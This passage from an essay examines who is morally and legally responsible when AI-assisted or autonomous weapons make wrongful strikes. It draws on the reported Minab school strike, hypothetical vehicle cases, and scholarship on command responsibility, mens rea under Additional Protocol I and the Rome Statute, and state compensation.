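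If these reports are right, the main contributions were as follows. The excuses are hypothetical examples of what people in each position could say.

| Who | What they reportedly did | A possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Left the site on record as a Guard facility | They had other priorities, and the databases warned that data were old |
| Designers of the software | Built a system that recommended the site | The system received a false record |
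| Central Command staff | Relied too much on the recommendation | A senior officer had to approve it |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Did not assess the site | Staff cuts and decisions by others kept them out |
| Senior commanders | Approved the strike despite the warnings | The war had begun and they needed targets quickly |

The analysts' excuse has some merit. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had traditionally concentrated more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. The specialists' excuse is better if others prevented them from doing their job. But the commanders' excuse is weak. A commander who reads that her intelligence is badly out of date can foresee that a building on the list may no longer be what it is recorded as, even if she does not know which building.

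The speed of an attack does not excuse senior commanders if they chose it themselves, just as drunkenness does not excuse a driver who chose to drink. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff may have prepared many of those targets earlier, but few officers could examine each one carefully at that pace.

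If Cohen's sources are right, Minab is not a problem of many hands in van de Poel's sense, because at least some individuals could fairly be blamed. Even if the failures went back years and involved several layers, as an official told Cohen, old failures by other people do not excuse an officer who ignored a warning about them. But the sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to protect their own agency by blaming another, so it would be unfair to condemn any particular officer on this evidence.

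The public mostly has trouble finding out who did what. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military began a formal investigation in March that was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. Cohen wrote that Central Command received a first version of the report in April and let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. This kept the lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, although one official said the investigation was meant to replace it.

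*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had asked repeatedly for the findings, including in July. President Trump said that month that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described a review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system. But O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

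David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, somebody could have asked at that point how old the record was, though we still don't know what that human knew. In a strike like the one at Minab, it seems fairest to blame the officer who approved the target despite a warning. With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the particular building, so that officer might not exist.

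### Dividing responsibility by contribution

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that armies can divide responsibility for autonomous weapons much as they already divide it for soldiers. Commanders use orders and rules of engagement to limit what soldiers may do, and they can limit weapons in similar ways. Developers are responsible for behaviour that results from the hardware or software, but the officers and officials who permitted or constrained that behaviour share the responsibility. How much blame each deserves depends on how much they contributed, by acting or failing to act.

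This is a useful way to begin an inquiry because it stops each group from blaming the others as if only one could be at fault. It works well where several people behaved badly. If a company hid a defect and a commander ignored the weapon's limits, both are to blame, and neither can use the other's conduct as an excuse.

Schulzke's proposal doesn't help with the minibus, where everybody behaved reasonably. If none of ten people deserves any blame, they cannot each deserve a tenth of it. The size of a person's contribution is also a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. At Minab, whoever fired the missiles contributed far more directly than the officer who ignored a warning, but probably had less reason to suspect a mistake. Schulzke therefore first needs to explain what makes a contribution wrongful.

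Taddeo and Blanchard also doubt that investigators could always establish who contributed what. A weapon's behaviour may result from many interactions between people and software, and a state may keep its records secret. They object that finding the people who caused a result does not show that any of them intended it. This objection is less serious, since we often blame careless people for harm they did not intend.

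Comparisons with soldiers also leave out the soldier's own responsibility. Oimann and Salatino describe an experiment by Markus Kneer and Markus Christen in which people in Japan, Germany and the United States judged a war crime. They held a commander who sent an autonomous weapon at least as responsible as one who sent a human pilot, but less responsible than the pilot himself. Ordinary people's judgements may be mistaken, but these suggest that replacing the pilot with a machine does not pass all of his responsibility to the commander.

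The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further than Schulzke and separates responsibility from fault. He argues that if a network of people causes harm, everyone in it should be held fully responsible, even if nobody was careless, so that they are all more careful next time. This incentive might well make weapons safer, but it does not show that the engineer who chose a sensible threshold deserves blame for the minibus.

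### Joint responsibility and new roles

Seumas Miller thinks people can hold responsibility together without dividing it into shares. In his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does his or her part, correctly believing that together they will achieve an end they all have. Each must also have that end only because the others have it. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films the man, analysts confirm the report, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds each of these people individually responsible for the man's death, jointly with the others, as well as for their own contribution.

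This avoids dividing responsibility into shares too small to matter, and keeps it with people, as Thompson wanted. At Minab, the staff who proposed the target, the officers who approved it and the crew who fired all aimed to destroy a Guard facility, so they jointly carried out the attack. But Miller distinguishes responsibility from blame. To decide who deserves blame for the children's deaths, we would still have to ask what each person knew and could have done.

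The account fits less well for people further removed from the attack. A programmer who writes image-recognition code for many customers may not know that any of them makes weapons. A legal reviewer wants the army to have lawful weapons, but has no aim concerning an attack on a particular base four years later. Miller includes designers and manufacturers in the collective, so the shared end would have to be something broad, such as defending the country, which does little to connect them with a particular strike.

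Software also disrupts the joint action. Miller imagines an analyst and an operator who share the aim of killing a man if and only if they know that he is laying a bomb. He argues that two machines doing the same jobs would not be acting jointly, because they could not share an aim in this way. If a machine replaces only the analyst, the operator acts on a judgement that no colleague has vouched for. Something close to this may have happened at Minab if staff simply accepted Maven's recommendations. Miller warns against relying too heavily on machines in this way and wants analysts to form independent judgements, but they need time to do so.

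When nobody is responsible under the existing roles, Miller would redesign the roles. An army can attach a new duty to a post, and whoever takes the post then has that duty. His proposal covers weapons that a human directs or can override, since he considers lethal weapons that nobody can override unacceptable. In one of his difficult cases, a single attacker threatens a massacre and only the weapon can react in time. The operator can physically override it but has no time to judge whether she should. Miller places responsibility for deploying such a weapon on the commanders who decided on it beforehand, which seems fairer than blaming the operator.

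Miller also suggests that a whole unit might be criminally liable for a very bad outcome, even if many members contributed very little or merely failed to report what others were doing. Commanders would generally face heavier punishment than their subordinates. This could deal with contributions too small to punish separately, but it risks punishing a clerk for a general's decision. To guard against this, Miller defines the unit as the members who were jointly culpable. Somebody must then establish that these members were culpable, and in the minibus case there would be no culpable members to punish.

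### Accepting responsibility in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard propose that people accept responsibility instead of waiting for others to assign it. Anyone who designs, develops or deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may do something nobody predicted. She takes what they call a moral gambit if she goes ahead willingly, after taking every available measure to reduce the danger, and agrees to answer for both intended and unforeseen results. Nobody can order her to take it, and it does not come automatically with a job. They reject proposals to make senior officials answerable just because of their office, since this could turn those officials into scapegoats.

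Someone who takes the gambit clearly meets the ownership part of the tracing condition and cannot later say she thought the weapon was somebody else's concern. If nobody will take it, that is also useful information, because the people who know the weapon best may have good reasons to refuse.

But agreeing to take the blame doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy. A man who confesses to his brother's burglary to protect him is still not guilty of it. If it is fair to blame the person who took the gambit, it is because she knowingly ran a serious risk, and her promise is mainly evidence that she knew. She also learns nothing about the weapon by making the promise. Taddeo and Blanchard recognise this and recommend that decision-makers have a high level of technical understanding, that armies buy systems people can interpret, and that those who use a weapon receive information about its development.

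An army may also find it hard to keep the choice voluntary. A captain who refuses may expect to lose her next promotion, and an engineer her job. Taddeo and Blanchard say that people who decide on deployment take the gambit only insofar as they have a choice, so many of the people involved may never take it.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, meaning those not intended to kill or permanently injure people. A weapon that destroys equipment could qualify, provided its users had reduced the risk of deaths as far as possible. Whoever took the gambit with a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and soldiers may accept that an enemy will kill them on purpose, but not that a machine will kill them by behaving unexpectedly. They conclude that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. They do not identify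 anyone we could fairly blame for what these weapons do, and argue that nobody should deploy a weapon if it is unclear whom we could fairly blame.

### Giving each danger to somebody beforehand

A lifeguard is responsible for a swimming pool before anyone gets into difficulty. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish this forward-looking responsibility, a duty to make sure something is done, from blame for what has already happened. Before deploying a weapon, an army could likewise assign each foreseeable kind of error to a named person who must prevent it, rather than wait until after a strike to ask who is to blame.

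The change still lets us blame people, because, as Seumas Miller says, a person who had a duty and failed to perform it is responsible for that failure. Suppose one officer at Central Command had the duty to check the age of the intelligence on every proposed target, and the power to remove a target from the list. If she had left the school on the list without checking, we could fairly blame her. If she had removed it and a general had put it back, we could fairly blame the general.

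A duty is fair only if the person has the means to perform it. EconoTimes reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about their role. If leaders assign a duty and then take away the staff needed to perform it, they should bear much of the blame for any failure. Otherwise, the people assigned these duties will be blamed for failures they lacked the means to prevent.

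Designers and buyers need duties too. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent such harm, so they do not get them. A procurement official with a duty to ask for an alert about old intelligence could have made the warnings at Minab harder to bypass. Lewis also thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and an army can make someone responsible for checking them.

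Separate duties can still leave gaps between them. In the minibus case, the labelling, the threshold, the reviewer's limit and the choice of village were each acceptable on their own, but dangerous in combination. Someone would need the job of examining them together, much as someone had to combine the armed vehicle's error rates with the weather forecast. That person would need access to the contractor's records and the mission plan, and the authority to delay the mission.

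Even she might do everything well and still miss a weakness that no reasonable person could have found. Nobody would deserve blame for the strike, and punishing her would only discourage others from taking the job. The commander should still stop using the weapon in similar places, the designers should look for the cause, and the reviewer should reconsider his approval. Someone should also tell the families what happened, which the Pentagon had not done publicly nine months after Minab.

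## Would the law hold any of them liable for a wrongful strike?

Criminal courts also ask what each person knew and controlled when they decide whom to blame for a death that many people contributed to. In an example from *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022), an army programs a weapon to attack tanks, but it destroys a bus full of civilians.

Suppose nobody intended the wrongful strike. In tests, the weapon mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank in 1% of engagements. The designers reported this error rate, the reviewer approved the weapon for country roads, the commander chose a road where her intelligence showed little civilian traffic, and an operator switched the weapon on.

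A conviction requires more than the tracing condition does, so an acquittal would not prove that nobody controlled the weapon. Prosecutors must prove a physical element, which includes the accused's act and the circumstances that make it criminal, and a mental element, usually some form of intention or knowledge.

### Did the commander attack the bus?

The commander never saw the bus, which software selected. Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the commander still performed the act that the crime requires. The International Criminal Court's definition of attacking civilians separately requires that the accused directed an attack and that civilians were its object. The commander directed an attack when she deployed the weapon, and the weapon's mistake made civilians the object of that attack. Gaeta points out that the same reasoning applies when a conventional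 weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target.

Gaeta regards the weapon as a tool, even if it is unpredictable. She mentions that an American court convicted a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. The driver had a duty to watch the road, whereas a commander may be unable to watch or stop her weapon. But the commander still chose to use it. If the law treated the software as the attacker, an army could escape liability by buying weapons with more autonomy.

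### What did she know?

Two treaties set different standards for the commander's state of mind. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness. The Protocol has no court of its own, so it relies on states to prosecute offenders.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians a crime, whether or not anybody is hurt. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. In 2014 the court's appeals chamber interpreted this to mean that the accused must have been virtually certain that the consequence would follow.

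Lawyers disagree about whether Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers dolus eventualis, the state of mind of a person who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets the article as excluding both dolus eventualis and recklessness. Bo agrees that it excludes recklessness but considers dolus eventualis an open question. The Yugoslavia tribunal was less demanding than the Rome Statute. Gaeta explains that it seems to have required intention only for the attack itself, and accepted recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians.

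If the passengers died, the two treaties would probably lead to these results:

| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| She was practically certain that the attack would hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| She knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| She should have known of the risk but did not | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

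The commander in the example would probably not be liable under either standard. She knew of a 1% error rate, but she chose a quiet road, so the risk may well have been reasonable. If she had chosen a road with a bus every ten minutes, a court might find her reckless, but she still would not have been virtually certain of hitting a bus.

If a weapon has a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one wrongful strike over 500 engagements is more than 99%. A general who runs the whole campaign could therefore be virtually certain that the weapon will hit civilians at some point, without being certain about any particular attack. It is doubtful that this knowledge would be enough for liability, because the crime concerns an individual attack on civilians. The Rome Statute comes close to requiring that the general foresee the particular wrongful strike, while the knowledge part of the tracing condition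 requires only that the general foresee that kind of strike.

This gives officers an incentive to leave test reports unread, since reading them and using the weapon anyway would give prosecutors evidence of what the officers knew and make it harder to plead ignorance. Additional Protocol I reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because even recklessness requires awareness of some risk.

Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, examined the mental element for attacks that people carry out with semi-autonomous weapons or with AI that helps them choose targets. *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the Asser Institute's summary of the article, explains that accepting the lower standard of dolus eventualis would often not be enough to convict anyone. Working with machines changes the conditions in which people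 think and decide, so they may never have the awareness of risk that even dolus eventualis requires.

The charge may also fit badly. Bo (2022) points out that a weapon's mistakes are most likely to break the rule of distinction, but neither treaty defines a separate war crime of attacking indiscriminately in breach of that rule. International courts have instead prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo finds this awkward because someone who fires without a specific target is usually risking hitting civilians, not trying to hit them. The Rome Statute does make launching a disproportionate attack a separate crime, but the accused must know that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, and the commander in the example expected none.

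It is unclear whether someone who could have stopped the weapon before it fired would be liable for failing to do so. The treaties mostly describe unlawful attacks as acts rather than omissions. Additional Protocol I does require states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. Most legal systems also require that the accused could have acted, which would protect an operator who had only a few seconds to intervene.

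As Bo notes, neither treaty makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions, such as verifying targets. A commander can therefore fail to find out what might trigger her weapon without committing a war crime.

### Can a weapon be her subordinate?

Superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, seems to offer another way to convict the commander. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if forces under her control committed a crime, she knew or should have known about it, and she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or have it punished. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty.

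In 2020, Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued that an autonomous weapon can count as a subordinate for this purpose. A commander can withdraw it, change its task or confine it to an area, much as she can with soldiers. They accept that the weapon has no guilty mind, but think it is enough that it carries out the physical element of the crime. They compare it to a soldier with an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Some lawyers hold that his commander can still be guilty of failing to prevent what he did.

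Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects this argument because the doctrine concerns control over people, whom a commander can discipline or report to prosecutors. Commanders can withdraw or confine any weapon, but nobody calls a cruise missile a subordinate. Reprogramming a machine or switching it off is not a punishment. Spadaro adds that a soldier with an excuse is an exceptional case, whereas a machine can never form the necessary intention.

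Spadaro's reading fits the doctrine better, because the doctrine exists to make commanders answer for crimes that other people commit. If the weapon counted as a subordinate, the commander could be guilty of failing to prevent a crime that no person had committed. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof, whom Spadaro quotes, considers it unjust to convict commanders for actions they can neither predict nor punish.

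The operator is human and does count as a subordinate. But he only switched the weapon on, with no reason to expect it to hit a bus. Since the operator committed no crime, the commander can't be held responsible for one. The doctrine could apply if the operator had knowingly let the weapon keep firing at buses, and the commander had heard about it and done nothing. Prosecutors would still have to persuade the court that the operator's failure to stop the weapon was itself a crime.

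The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), uses the doctrine differently. He does not treat the weapon as a subordinate but uses the commander's existing duties to define meaningful human control. On his definition, the weapon's design must allow commanders to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
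- investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

Matthew Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. Its commander uses it only on stretches of road far from towns when there is little traffic, and she sets up roadblocks. She saves her helicopters for the towns, where their pilots can better tell soldiers from civilians. These measures require her to know how the weapon errs, so his definition includes much of the knowledge part of the tracing condition. Spadaro likewise thinks the duty to take constant care to spare civilians implicitly requires commanders to understand their weapons.

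He accepts that the commander commits no crime if the weapon makes an error nobody could have foreseen, and says the same is true of a satellite-guided bomb with an unexpected fault. But he argues that this can happen only once. After that, the commander must investigate or report the error, and could be criminally liable if she keeps using the weapon without doing so. Spadaro agrees that a first malfunction puts everyone on notice, and thinks a superior may have to stop using the weapon until engineers fix it. Gaeta suggests that someone who uses a weapon with a history of such errors might even act with intent.

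But a weapon can go on to make new kinds of error. An inquiry into why it hit a bus in sunshine may not reveal that it will mistake lorries for tanks in snow. Even a commander who knows about the first error knows only that there is a risk of another. If she uses the weapon again and it still errs only 1% of the time, she may be reckless under Additional Protocol I, but she would probably lack the intent that the Rome Statute requires.

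The investigation might not find the cause either. For this reason, Matthew Miller thinks it is essential that people can understand the AI. If they can't, he expects that commanders will have to severely restrict the weapon or stop using it.

### Could a court convict the designers?

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and designers usually finish their work in peacetime, with no particular war in mind. Gaeta concludes that, in principle, programmers cannot be guilty of war crimes when a weapon fails. Bo argues that they can be, because they partly decide how a weapon will comply with the law, and this control continues after someone else begins to use it. In her view, they might be guilty if they could understand and foresee the risk of a crime.

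The argument about timing is weaker for modern software. If an engineer sends weekly updates to the front to counter the enemy's latest disguises, her work is plainly connected with that war. Prosecutors would still have to prove the mental element and a causal link between her work and the crime.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects the causal link to depend on what the designer could foresee, and warns that opaque software may make this impossible to establish. A defence lawyer could also argue that the reviewer's approval or the commander's decision broke the causal chain. The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians does not require a death, so prosecutors would not have to prove what caused one, but they would still have to connect the designer with the attack.

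They might instead charge her with aiding a crime. The Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they do so for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who hopes to protect her country from tanks has no such purpose. She also can't be an accomplice unless somebody else committed or attempted a crime, and in the bus example nobody did.

If the designers had concealed the 1% error rate, they would deserve much more blame, but the concealment would not by itself make them war criminals. A prosecutor might do better with a charge under national law, such as fraud. The clearest case is a designer who wants the weapon to kill civilians. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, states that people who develop a weapon with that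 intention could be criminally responsible.

### Could a court convict the reviewer?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to review weapons on states, and the Protocol does not list a bad review among its grave breaches. Gaeta suggests that courts might interpret the duty as also applying to the individuals who study, develop or acquire a weapon. A serious violation could then make them criminally responsible for failing to determine that the weapon was illegal. She acknowledges that nobody has properly explored this idea yet.

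Even on that theory, a "serious violation" seems to require more than an honest mistake. It might cover a reviewer who approved the weapon without opening the test reports, but probably not one who considered the 1% error rate and wrongly judged it acceptable.

The other doctrines fit the reviewer even less well. He did not launch the attack, he does not command the people who did, and he did not approve the weapon to help anyone commit a crime. His army could discipline or dismiss him for careless work, but he probably faces the smallest risk of prosecution of the three if he wrongly approves a weapon, even though he has the clearest duty to ask whether it is lawful.

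No court has tested most of these arguments. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system. There was therefore no known case against a reviewer for approving such a system.

### Is this gap any worse than the one we already have?

The SIPRI report identified four obstacles to tracing violations to individuals or states. States disagreed about what the law of war requires of people who develop and use these weapons. The weapons' unpredictability revived old disputes about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. So many people took part in developing and using the weapons that it was hard to say who had to do what. Opaque software could hamper investigations, although digital logs might make some decisions easier to trace. Bo and colleagues urged states to settle who should do what, when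 and where.

In later work, Gaeta convincingly explains who carries out the attack, and Spadaro shows why commanders cannot answer for a weapon as they would for a soldier. But the dispute about recklessness remains, and it matters most for unintended strikes.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks critics exaggerate the problem. Heller (2023) argues that stress, bias and emotion distort soldiers' decisions, and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. In passages that Bo quotes, he adds that a soldier commits no crime either if he attacks a vehicle he mistakes for a tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. On this view, the accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with soldiers.

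The bus example supports him on this point, because a court would probably also have acquitted a human pilot who honestly mistook the bus for a tank.

Bo accepts that there is already a gap but not that it is inevitable. She argues that errors belong to the whole system of people and machines, because people label the data, software proposes targets and other people act on those proposals. Counting human and machine errors separately is therefore misleading. She also doubts that anyone has good enough statistics on human targeting errors to compare the two.

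Bo fears that courts will blame the wrong person or nobody at all. As automation took over more of the work of flying, people kept blaming pilots for accidents, though pilots controlled less. Courts might treat operators or commanders the same way. She wants lawyers to reconsider what counts as an act, a guilty mind and a cause when control is spread over many people and machines.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the comparison is empirical. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon would have to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that situation. He accepts that people may trust a machine too much, but notes that they can also cause harm by ignoring accurate recommendations. His reply is mainly about accuracy and does not directly answer Bo's argument about accountability.

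Whether the gap grows also depends on whether we measure it by the number of strikes for which no court could convict anyone or by their share of all wrongful strikes. Suppose human crews would hit 100 civilian vehicles during a war, 10 of them through provable crimes, while autonomous weapons would hit 40, none through a provable crime. The number would fall from 90 to 40, but the share would rise from 90% to 100%. On these invented figures, Heller has a strong case for using the weapons, since they would spare 60 vehicles and the people in them. But hitting fewer vehicles wouldn't mean that anyone understood why the weapons hit the other 40.

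### Can the state pay when nobody is guilty?

The bus passengers' families may want compensation as well as a conviction. They can look to the state for compensation because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A 1907 treaty contains almost the same rule.

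Bérénice Boutin argued in 2023 that if nobody can intervene after launch, the link between any person's conduct and the violation is too weak for the ordinary rule to apply. She would instead treat the weapon as operating under the state's direction and control. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) similarly suggests it might be fairer to treat future fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state that fields them.

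Gaeta considers such solutions unnecessary. The law treats soldiers' conduct as the state's because they act on its behalf, whether or not they caused the violation in any ordinary sense. Soldiers launched the weapon, so the state carried out the attack. She warns that holding states to the law would become even harder if they could blame unpredictable software.

A claim against the state can therefore succeed even if no one satisfies the tracing condition. The claimant only has to show that the state's armed forces carried out the attack and that it broke the law, not that a commander understood the weapon or an engineer felt answerable for it. A claim over the attack at Minab would not depend on identifying the officer who ignored the warnings.

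Proving that an attack broke the law may still be difficult. States keep much of the evidence secret, and lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the rules on targeting when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. Gaeta argues that such a mistake can still violate many of the rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. If she is wrong, the state might owe the families nothing, because its commander had good reason to think the road was nearly empty.

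Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would avoid this difficulty. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, usually without any criminal conviction. In 2016 she proposed making states liable in tort for serious harm that autonomous weapons cause, and in 2022 she extended the idea to war in general. States would pay for the harm they cause civilians even if the attack was lawful. Many legal systems already apply this rule to dangerous activities, so a company that uses explosives may have to pay for damage to a neighbour's house even if it took every precaution.

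War torts remain a proposal, and states that expect to fight wars have an obvious reason to resist them. In the bus example, they would allow the families to receive compensation without anyone falsely calling the commander a criminal. Liability would also give the state a financial reason to test its weapons and investigate their errors, though a rich state might still decide that compensating families for occasional strikes on buses is cheaper than finding out why the strikes keep happening.
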